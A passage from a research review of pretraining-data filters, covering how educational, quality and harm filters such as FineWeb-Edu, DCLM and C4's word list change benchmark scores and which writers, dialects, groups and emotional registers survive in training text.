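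These effects carried over to different kinds of models. This is surprising because a model that generates training text seems to pass on hidden traits only to closely related models. The AI company Anthropic trained models on number sequences written by a model that had a favourite animal. The preference passed from one copy of GPT-4.1 nano to another, but not to Qwen2.5. The LessWrong post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that such experiments are fragile and that only a few traits transfer.

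Selection may therefore be the more reliable way to pass traits from one model family to another, which supports the inheritance argument. But for post-training, the researchers chose the 3% of pairs that best conveyed a trait. A filter for educational value isn't designed to select for a trait of this kind, and pretraining works differently from post-training. The experiments show that inheritance by selection is possible, but they don't show that FineWeb-Edu causes it.

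The last step, from a model's training text to its preferences as a grader, lacks a direct test. It also determines whether a taste fades or builds up over generations. Suppose that each generation inherits a fraction g of the previous one's taste and acquires an amount a from other sources:

tₙ₊₁ = a + g tₙ

If g is below 1, the taste settles at a / (1 − g), which is 1.25a for g = 0.2 and 10a for g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, it keeps growing. To measure g, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text chosen by different graders and compare the grades those models give.

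### Benchmark gains and the 60/40 mix

The main argument for FineWeb-Edu is its benchmark results. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a science test. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu also reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next-best dataset took 300 billion to produce a similar result. A developer with limited computing power could reasonably accept a narrower range of tone to get similar scores with less training.

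Developers can also make up for the narrowness by adding other text. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, whose reference texts include synthetic instructions and Reddit answers, and describes DCLM as more diverse and conversational.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
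| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

They chose the 60/40 mix because it kept most of the strengths of both datasets. It averaged 52.0 over these six tests, against 51.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 51.5 for DCLM. The opposite mix, with 40% FineWeb-Edu, averaged 51.0, less than either dataset alone, so some of these differences are probably noise. The benchmarks give little reason to prefer one dataset to the other, so developers are fairly free to choose between them on grounds such as tone.

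### Mixing by topic and format

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, provide the figures needed to estimate what the 60/40 mix does to the range of writing. Their tool, WebOrganizer, sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They applied both quality filters to the same 200 billion tokens of web text and kept the best-scoring 30 billion or so. The last column below combines their results in SmolLM2's proportions:

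| Format (% of text) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter | 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 11.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 20.1 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter almost eliminates reviews and roughly halves the share of comments. Mixing in DCLM restores blogs and comments to nearly their original shares, but not reviews. SmolLM2's actual proportions will differ somewhat because its developers started from different pools of text.

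Restoring the share of blogs doesn't restore the kinds of blogs the filter removed. Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's effect comes from its mix of topics and formats. They kept the mix that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces but picked pages at random within each topic and format. The random pages gave 84% of the filter's benchmark gain but accounted for much less of the change in the text itself. Perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 12.1 without a quality filter to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's, but only to 12.9 with the random pages. About two thirds of the increase therefore came from which pages the filter chose within each topic and format. For the DCLM filter, the share was about four fifths.

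These results suggest the filter could select pages less strictly within each format and keep most of its benchmark gain. If the filter favors calm pages within a format, less strict selection would also preserve more of the original variety in tone.

Wettig and colleagues combined quality filters with a mix of topics and formats tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag. To find the mix, they trained 512 small models on different mixes for each set of categories (topics and formats) and fitted a regression to the results. Adding the mix to FineWeb-Edu's filter raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score from 54.2 to 56.2, while training on unfiltered text gave 51.6. On HellaSwag, where the filter alone had done worse than no filter, accuracy rose from 56.0 to 62.5.

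Tuning the mix addresses the complaint that educational filtering is too narrow for common-sense tests, but it may not help with tone. The tuned mix contains almost no user reviews and only 0.3% creative writing, while tutorials and academic writing make up 37%. A developer who wants to preserve emotional or personal writing has to target it explicitly.

### Separate grades for accuracy, engagement and structure

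Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, split educational value into six scores, including factual accuracy, which FineWeb-Edu's prompt omits, and engagement. Pages score well on engagement if they have relatable examples, an inviting tone and memorable imagery. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of pages on one criterion at a time, and a smaller model learned to give each page a score. The scores s imply that the grader prefers page j to page i with probability

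1 / (1 + e^−(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

On new pairs, the smaller model agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 92% of the time.

Among pages that had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, FineWeb-Edu's own score had a correlation of only 0.042 with engagement, so it barely predicts how inviting those pages are. The relationship could be stronger on the unfiltered web, because limiting the range of a score usually weakens its correlations.

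Garrod and colleagues then kept the pages that scored above the median on accuracy, engagement and structure, which left 16% of the documents. Models trained on mixes with this text averaged 39.0% on nine tests, compared with 38.1% for FineWeb-Edu. They had also accidentally made a version with a stricter threshold for structure and looser ones for accuracy and engagement, which reached 39.6%. They trained only one model on each mix, so these gains could partly be luck.

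Developers can use engagement scores to select for a warmer tone, though GPT-4.1-mini then determines what counts as warm. When Garrod and colleagues scored about 15,800 other teaching materials, engagement scores rose strongly with suitability for primary school and fell as the material became more advanced. Filtering for engagement might therefore add more writing for children than warm writing for adults.

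## Whose writing the filters keep and drop

The values in a body of text depend partly on who wrote it and partly on how it describes people. A filter can remove transgender teenagers' own writing, such as a blog, or descriptions of them probably written by other people, such as a newspaper article. Researchers studying quality filters have mostly looked at who wrote the text, while those studying harm filters have mostly looked at the people it mentions.

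### School newspapers under GPT-3's filter

Web pages rarely come with information about their writers, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* uses school newspapers instead. It combines 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools published between 2010 and 2019 with official data about each school and its area. The researchers scored the articles with their replica of GPT-3's filter, which favours text resembling books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit.

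A regression on 968 of the schools estimates how much each characteristic changes a newspaper's average score when the others stay the same:

| Difference between schools | Change in average score (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
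| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

These effects are modest, and all the characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, but the effects add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees, and one in an entirely rural county, where 20% do, if the urban school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost four times as much. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article that scores 0.42 is nearly twice as likely to be included as one that scores 0.30.

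The characteristic responsible is harder to identify. When the researchers controlled for the county's Republican vote share, the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant, because all three tend to go together. Education and school size remained significant. Subject matter and length may also explain part of the gap. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and each doubling of length added 9 points. The regression on schools did not control for either, and students at large urban schools may write longer articles about national politics.

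### What the filter treats as good writing

The researchers also compared the filter with three other standards of quality. The filter gave news articles from outlets that fact-checkers had rated high for accuracy about the same scores as articles from outlets rated low, with no significant difference across about 17,600 articles. Its scores for 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether adverts make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays about whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than fan fiction.

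Sociolinguists use the term *language ideology* for the often unspoken beliefs by which people justify treating some ways of speaking and writing as better than others. One example is the belief that newspaper English is inherently clearer and more correct than other kinds. A developer can build such a belief into a filter, and so favor the people who write that way, without holding any view about rural teenagers. OpenAI chose books, Wikipedia and links popular on Reddit as its examples of good text, and certain groups write or select most of that text. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

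The researchers argue that every way of choosing text involves some language ideology. This includes the standards they used for comparison, such as the Pulitzer Prizes, about 84% of which had gone to men by 2016. They recommend that developers state which standard they have chosen and why it suits the model's purpose. This is reasonable because a filter that favours election coverage over restaurant reviews may be right for a model used in political research but wrong for one that helps people write to their friends.

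### Websites whose owners describe themselves

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and census data describe a writer's neighbourhood, not the writer. Lucy and colleagues got closer to individual authors by collecting 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. From those pages they extracted the owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation or other social role. They then ran ten filters on a different page from each site: five quality models, one set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, and four language identifiers, which estimate whether a page is in English.

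For the quality models, they looked at which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top 10% by score, and which would be removed if the developer dropped only the bottom 10%. If a role had no relation to the score, about 10% of its pages would be kept in the first case and about 10% removed in the second.

| Quality model | Roles it keeps most in the top 10% | Roles it drops most in the bottom 10% |
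|---|---|---|
| Classifier: Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Classifier: Reddit links | game developers 43%, game designers 39% | home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Classifier: pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Classifier: Wikipedia | laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
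| Perplexity: Wikipedia | law clerks 30%, litigators 26% | jewellery designers 17%, lighting designers 16% |

The filters' preferences for roles mostly follow their preferences for topics. In a regression that included topic, continent, page length and whether the owner was an individual or an organisation, many topics had stronger effects on quality scores than the other categories did. Home inspectors' pages probably score low because they advertise a service. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality models, but a country's scores had no significant relation to its GDP.

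Nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. With the classifier most like GPT-3's, 15% of individuals' pages ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations' pages. The organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. This pattern should help personal writing get through the filters, although a page by an individual may still be impersonal.

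The filters often disagreed. Two of the quality models learned from Wikipedia, one as a classifier and one through perplexity, but their average scores for 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. The choice of filter can also affect whose beliefs are represented in the pages it keeps. The classifier trained on Reddit links put 31% of atheists' pages in its top tenth, while fastText, a popular language identifier, put 32% of Christians' pages in its top tenth. The fastText result matters less in practice, because developers normally use language identifiers to remove low-scoring pages rather than to select the highest-scoring ones.

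Pages from Asia fared poorly under several filters. The rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. CLD2, the language identifier used for The Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of Eastern Asian sites belonged to a topic about equipment and product quality, which scored poorly everywhere. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, all four language identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores. Some of these pages repeat their text in a second language, and in others the identifiers misclassify the names of people, places and products as foreign text.

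### African American Language

Many Black Americans speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means he drives habitually, and "he at home" needs no "is". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training corpora for this variety, using an existing classifier built from tweets. The classifier assigned 0.18% of documents to it in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Selecting FineWeb pages for educational value therefore seems to cut the share to about a thirtieth.

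Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to documents in African American Language than to documents in White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia. All the scores were put on a common scale before they were compared, so the results show which variety each filter scored higher on average, but not how many documents a particular threshold would remove.

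This preference may not all be about dialect. The test used documents that the tweet-based classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and the classifier seems least reliable when it is most confident. Three native speakers checked a sample of documents from C4, the dataset with the "bad words" list. They found features of the dialect in 45% of those with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The documents from RedPajama-v2 may contain similar junk, and those in African American Language were also about a third shorter than those in White Mainstream English. Some of the filters may have reacted to the junk or the length instead of the dialect.

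A second test used cleaner texts from transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the other two sources, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The test had no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it shows which uses of the dialect the filters are most likely to keep, but not whether they penalise the dialect itself. Transcripts of everyday speech are rare online, so the crawl contains few for the filters to keep.

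The African American Language that remains after filtering can also give a false picture of its speakers. In C4, about 12% of the documents classified as African American Language shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they found features of the dialect probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-made, and others were forum posts or companies' social media posts imitating the dialect to sell something. The native speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is weak evidence because they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. A looser filter would let in more of the dialect, but it might also let in more lyrics and marketing.

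### The C4 word list

Harm filters remove particular content, so they affect different people. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without its list of "bad words", which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive completions. The list removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens. Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word, so this filter tends to remove them, whereas GPT-3's filter favours them.

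Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They used the same tweet-based classifier as Deas and colleagues, so their rates may also be skewed by misclassified junk. But Deas and colleagues also ran a separate program that detects 17 grammatical features of African American Language, and all 17 were less common after the list was applied. This makes it less likely that the difference comes only from misclassification.

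Dodge and colleagues found that, among mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, the list was most likely to remove those of sexual orientation. They also grouped 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. However, in a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged only 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

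### Women, men and two kinds of filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier also broke down their counts of removed mentions by gender. All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher overall rate than mentions of men, while the two quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate.

| Filter | Mentions of men it removes | Mentions of women it removes | Women's share of remaining mentions |
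|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Classifier: Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Classifier: OpenWebText | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The figures combine separate counts for Western and post-colonial origins. The word list removes women at nearly twice the rate of men, but it removes so little that women's share hardly changes. The OpenWebText classifier removes women and men at more similar rates, but it raises women's share by ten times as much as the word list lowers it. Harm filters matter more for particular groups. Among Western women, they most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text.

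Quality filters are also no substitute for harm filters. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters flagged. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after filtering, which fits Longpre and colleagues' earlier finding that quality filtering made models more toxic.

### Flag rates for transgender people and world regions

A newer study reports much more dramatic differences. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four harm filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs after training. The table shows how often three of these systems flagged sentences that mention certain groups:

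| People or region mentioned | C4's word list | Dolma's toxicity classifier | Llama-Guard (guardrail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% |

Stranisci and colleagues computed these rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four harm filters had already flagged, so the results do not mean that the word list would remove three quarters of all writing about transgender people. The rates are also not directly comparable between groups, because each depends on how many sentences the other filters flag. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about cisgender people and 1,000 about transgender people, and the word list flags 48 in each set. If the other filters flag 52 more sentences about cisgender people but only 14 more about transgender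 people, the list's share of flagged sentences is 48% for cisgender people and 77% for transgender people, although it treats both groups identically. The reported gap may well reflect unequal treatment, since Dodge and colleagues found that the same list affects mentions of sexual orientation most, but measuring unequal treatment requires the sentences that no filter flagged.

The figures for Central America need particular caution. A list of mostly sexual terms accounts for 99.3% of the region's flagged sentences, most likely because of a batch of similar adult pages. The confidence intervals would not reveal this because they treat each sentence as independent. The filters also differ in what they look for. Hatebase, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%) because it lacks the slurs used against transgender people.

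Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students, interns on the project, to judge whether 500 sentences should be removed. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They agreed with each other 85% of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and mistakes are probably more common in such sentences. The students were also weighing the drawbacks of removing a sentence against those of keeping it, rather than judging whether it was toxic. For example, they marked an advert for call girls for keeping on the grounds that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The result suggests that people who consider the drawbacks of removal would remove much less than the filters do, but 88.5% is not an error rate for harm filters in general.

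### Do the filters just remove spam and abuse?

Developers can reply that they have good reasons to remove most of this text, and that filters drop more text from or about some groups only because those groups write, or appear in, more spam and abuse. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl even after filtering. The reply also fits several of the results above, including the home inspectors' adverts, the lists of rappers' names and probably the sentences about Central America. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some people may be glad to have a filter drop their pages, because they never agreed to let developers train on them.

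The reply explains the school newspapers less well. Students wrote these articles for their schools, so few can be spam or abuse, yet the filter's scores varied with local education and school size. The filter also let through unreliable news. The reply is therefore more convincing for harm filters and simple rules than for classifiers trained on a reference corpus.

Developers may also need to remove less junk than they assume. Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random letter strings to their training text. This made small models worse at predicting normal text, but the effect shrank as the models grew. Filtering still helped when computing power was limited. With enough computing power, a developer might be able to keep text from more kinds of writers with little loss in performance, though these experiments did not cover abuse or particular groups of authors.

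### From missing text to a model's attitude

Another reply, correct but incomplete, is that a model trained on little of a group's writing need not come to dislike the group. Dodge and colleagues say the more direct result of missing text is that models do worse on text from and about the group, though they did not test this. Such a model may misunderstand some users more often, through lack of skill rather than hostility.

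A model's attitude to a group is more likely to come from what the text left after filtering says about that group. Dodge and colleagues asked a model trained on C4 many questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model had to choose between two ethnicities, and nothing in the question favoured either. It tended to choose "Jewish" for good things and "Arab" for bad ones. To see whether C4 could be the source, they counted positive and negative words in its paragraphs that mention either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and 65.7% in those mentioning "Arab", which is consistent with the model's answers.

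This is a correlation, and Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown the text to be the cause. They also found that the gap varies by source, from 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles to none in Al Jazeera articles. A filter could therefore change how a model portrays Arabs by changing the mix of news sites, even if the number of mentions stayed the same. Dodge and colleagues have released C4 both with and without the word-list filter, so researchers could test this by measuring the gap in each version and then training a model on each.

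## Emotional register: how much feeling and personal experience remains

A filter could keep the same mix of writers and still remove much of what they say about their feelings. The measured loss depends on what a researcher counts as feeling, because the usual measures can give completely different results for the same page.

### Four measures of feeling

Suppose that someone whose husband died in the flood writes: "I put out two cups again this morning. I stood there until the kettle clicked off, then put his back in the cupboard." Most readers would recognise grief, but no word in the passage names a feeling, and nothing in it is hostile or rude. The table compares it with three other sentences about the flood. (The ratings are what each measure would probably give, not actual measurements.)

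| Text | Emotion words | Sentiment | Toxicity | Personal experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I put out two cups again this morning… | None | Neutral | Low | Yes |
| Police fear more deaths after the terrible flood. | Many | Negative | Low | No |
| Love your home again with a beautiful new kitchen! | Many | Positive | Low | No |
| The council are lying scum. | Some | Negative | High | No |

Emotion words are the easiest sign of feeling to measure. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions such as joy, sadness and fear. A text's score for an emotion is the number of words linked to it divided by the number of eligible words. The score doesn't account for context, so "not happy" may add to joy.

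A sentiment classifier labeled each sentence positive, negative or neutral. Its labels often capture a judgement rather than a feeling, as in "the pump is unreliable". Other classifiers flagged toxic and hateful sentences. Toxicity labels overlap with anger but miss grief, tenderness and joy.

Trhlik and colleagues applied these measures to the BabyLM corpus and a reconstruction of BERT's training text. The BabyLM corpus contains 100 million words, including speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, while the BERT corpus consists of Wikipedia and books. The BabyLM corpus had slightly more emotion words, especially for joy and surprise, and fewer neutral sentences. But 3.12% of its sentences were toxic, compared with 0.95% in the BERT corpus, so using toxicity as a measure of emotion would greatly overstate how much the two differ in emotion.

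Personal experience is the hardest of the four to measure. Counting the word "I" is a start, but the count includes sentences like "I accept the terms and conditions", which describe no personal experience. A human or machine rater has to judge the whole passage.

### The emotions of ten million web pages

In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier on 10 million random documents from RefinedWeb, a large web dataset, to estimate how common different emotions are online. Most documents were neutral or happy, and smaller numbers were sad, angry, fearful or otherwise emotional.

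The classifier combines eight models and chooses among nine labels, including sarcasm. Its training data contains about 324,000 examples, such as tweets, headlines and Reddit posts. In tests it recognised happiness well (an F1 score of 0.92) and disgust less well (0.66). It may make more mistakes on web pages, which are longer and more varied than its training examples.

Each document gets only one label. The program splits a long page into overlapping windows, classifies each one, and keeps the label with the highest confidence. A long page about drainage could count as happy because of one cheerful paragraph. The results therefore show how many pages contain a passage that the classifier confidently labels as emotional, rather than how much feeling the web contains. Many of the pages labelled happy may also be adverts, like the kitchen sentence above.

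Reichman and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions less accurately when the passage was emotional. It answered 48% correctly for neutral passages, but only 34% for sad ones and 31% for angry ones. A gap remained after training on the task. One possible reason is that neutral text dominates pretraining. If so, a filter that favours calm pages would make the problem worse. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the emotional passages may have been harder for other reasons.

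### Inner states in NarraDolma

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of personal experience in training text. Its three-sentence passages come from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens that includes web crawls, news, Reddit, Wikipedia and the old books of Project Gutenberg. People rated 400 passages, and the language model Gemma rated 25,000 more. Small classifiers trained on Gemma's ratings then scored about 13 million passages, which make up the NarraDolma dataset.

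Two of its twelve features are especially relevant. *Focalization* is how far a passage presents events through somebody's point of view, and *internal emotion* is how central a person's feelings are to the passage. Both are scored from 1 to 5. For emotion, 1 means the passage says nothing about how anyone feels, 2 means behaviour faintly implies a feeling, and 5 means feeling dominates the passage. The widow's two cups would probably score high on focalization but only about 2 on emotion, so even this scale may underrate restrained grief.

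The ratings are reasonably reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human raters agreed with each other on emotion at 0.71, and the classifier also agreed with human ratings at 0.71.

Scores for emotion, focalization and the three related features (thoughts, conflict and change in a person's condition) all cluster near 1, the bottom of the scale. References to time and place are much more common. Dolma as a whole probably contains even less inner experience than these scores suggest, because Johnson and colleagues oversampled stories. They took about three quarters of the passages from those that another classifier had judged likely to be narrative.

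When a trait is this rare, its average is a poor measure of what a filter has done. If 3% of passages score 4 for emotion and the rest score 1, the mean is 1.09, and removing every emotional passage would lower it only to 1.00. Researchers who want to know whether emotional writing remains after filtering should therefore count the high-scoring passages.

As expected, Reddit and Gutenberg score high on focalization and conflict and lower on anchoring events in time, while Wikipedia has the opposite profile. Among page types, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections score high on focalization. Tutorials score high on concreteness but low on most other features.

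### What a Wikipedia-like filter would probably remove

These profiles suggest that a filter favouring pages similar to Wikipedia would remove personal viewpoints and conflict and keep dates and places. This is an inference, because Johnson and colleagues compared sources, not the pages a filter keeps and drops. They also say they have not shown any causal effect on models.

Viewpoint, emotion and thoughts are closely correlated with one another (0.75 on average) and weakly, negatively correlated with references to time and place (−0.23). These correlations give a rough estimate of the effect. If a filter selected only for references to time and place and kept the top 10% of pages, the normal model from earlier would predict a fall in inner experience of about 0.4 standard deviations.

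Real filters also select for other things, some of which favour personal writing. Lucy and colleagues found that nearly every filter they tested favoured individuals' pages over organisations'. Selecting for popularity may also favour emotional writing, since high-scoring news on Reddit was more emotional.

We can also estimate a filter's effect on personal viewpoint from the kinds of page it keeps. Blogs, comments, creative writing and reviews, the four kinds that scored high on focalization, made up 35% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues filtered. Their share fell to 22% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and rose to 45% after the DCLM filter, both of which are widely used. If pages of each kind stayed equally personal, FineWeb-Edu would reduce personal viewpoint and DCLM would increase it.

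But pages of the same kind vary a lot. Within a typical format, the features' standard deviation is 0.89 times that of the whole dataset, so format accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. Source accounts for less than a tenth. Wikipedia pages vary much less than the dataset as a whole, but Reddit posts vary more, so a filter could keep many Reddit posts and still drop the personal ones.

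NarraDolma could help test the inference directly. Dolma divides its Common Crawl pages into a head, middle and tail, as CCNet does, and NarraDolma includes 1.5 million passages from the head and 2.0 million from the tail. If filtering for similarity to Wikipedia favors less emotional text, highly emotional passages should be rarer in the head, where perplexity is low, than in the tail. The comparison would have to correct for the oversampling of stories.

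### Models trained on a single register

Developers might accept the loss of personal writing if such writing contributed little to a model's abilities. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested what different registers contribute. They used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, repeating text where a register had too little. They avoided heavily cleaned data because cleaning might have removed more of some registers than others. The table gives each model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

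| Training text | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both instructive and informational | Pages with both labels | 46.5% |
| All registers in their natural mix | – | 45.7% |
| Description | Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7% |
| Instructions | Recipes, how-to guides | 44.7% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 44.1% |
| Informational | Wikis, information sites | 43.7% |
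| Discussion | Forums | 43.1% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 42.2% |
| News | News articles | 41.8% |
| Persuasion | Adverts, commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 35.8% |

Opinion did unexpectedly well. It matched instructions and beat news, which is often considered good training text, by almost three points. A mix of instructive and descriptive text scored 46.6%, about the same as FineWeb, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5%. Adding narrative as well gave 47.2%, and then adding forum discussions gave 46.4%. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

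Models trained on opinion were among the best on tests of common sense, social situations and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Those trained on narrative also did well on the last two but were barely better than guessing on hard science questions. This fits the idea that a model learns about people from text in which they explain what they did and why. However, even the models that improved most on the social reasoning test gained only about three percentage points during training.

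A model trained only on news scored higher on a broad exam and on hard science questions than one trained on the full narrative register, which includes news. It scored lower on most other tests, so the rest of the register, such as blogs, probably contributed much of narrative's advantage.

All nine benchmarks measure skill, not tone. The model chooses among given answers, so it could correctly identify why someone in a story is upset and still write impersonal, unemotional prose. Myntti and colleagues note that the tests put the lyrical model at a disadvantage because none rewards poetic ability.

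Developers who chose registers by these results would drop songs and forum discussions but keep reviews and opinion blogs, so selecting for benchmark scores need not remove all personal writing. The FineWeb-Edu filter removes about nine tenths of user reviews and may be discarding text that improves those scores.

### Ablations on toxicity

Researchers running filtering ablations have studied toxicity more than any other part of emotional register. In the main early study, from 2023, Longpre and colleagues used 28 models and found a trade-off between performance and toxic output. To measure toxic output, they gave each model prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The table shows the results for harmless prompts and models trained on C4.

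| Filter | Text kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% |
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | 41.9% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | 19.8% |
| C4's word list | 79% | 31.8% |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | 46.0% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | 44.7% |
| Reversed: drops the highest-quality text | 73% | 44.3% |

Toxicity filtering has a large effect, which grows steadily as the filter gets stricter. This is good evidence that models reproduce at least one aspect of the tone of their training text. The strictest filter also made models about 5% worse at recognising toxic text after further training on that task, while removing the least toxic documents made them slightly better at it.

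The evidence that quality filtering increases toxicity is weaker. The increase is a few points, it does not grow as the filter gets stricter, and removing the best text instead of the worst had a similar effect. On another set of prompts, about gender, race and religion, the researchers report the unfiltered C4 model's toxicity rate as 3.4% in one place and 3.9% in another. The quality-filtered models scored between 3.8% and 4.3%, which means much of the apparent increase depends on which baseline one uses.

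Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing books lowered their overall measure of toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%, though Wikipedia made up only 2% of the data. The Wikipedia result suggests that a small amount of calm text can affect a model's tone, but it is a single comparison.

Later work complicates the case for removing toxic text. Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, wanted to know why more toxic training data made toxicity easier to remove afterwards. Language models seem to represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and changing one concept disturbs others. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

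Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to every other direction and 1 if it coincides with another. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept was more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the rare concept became more common in the data.

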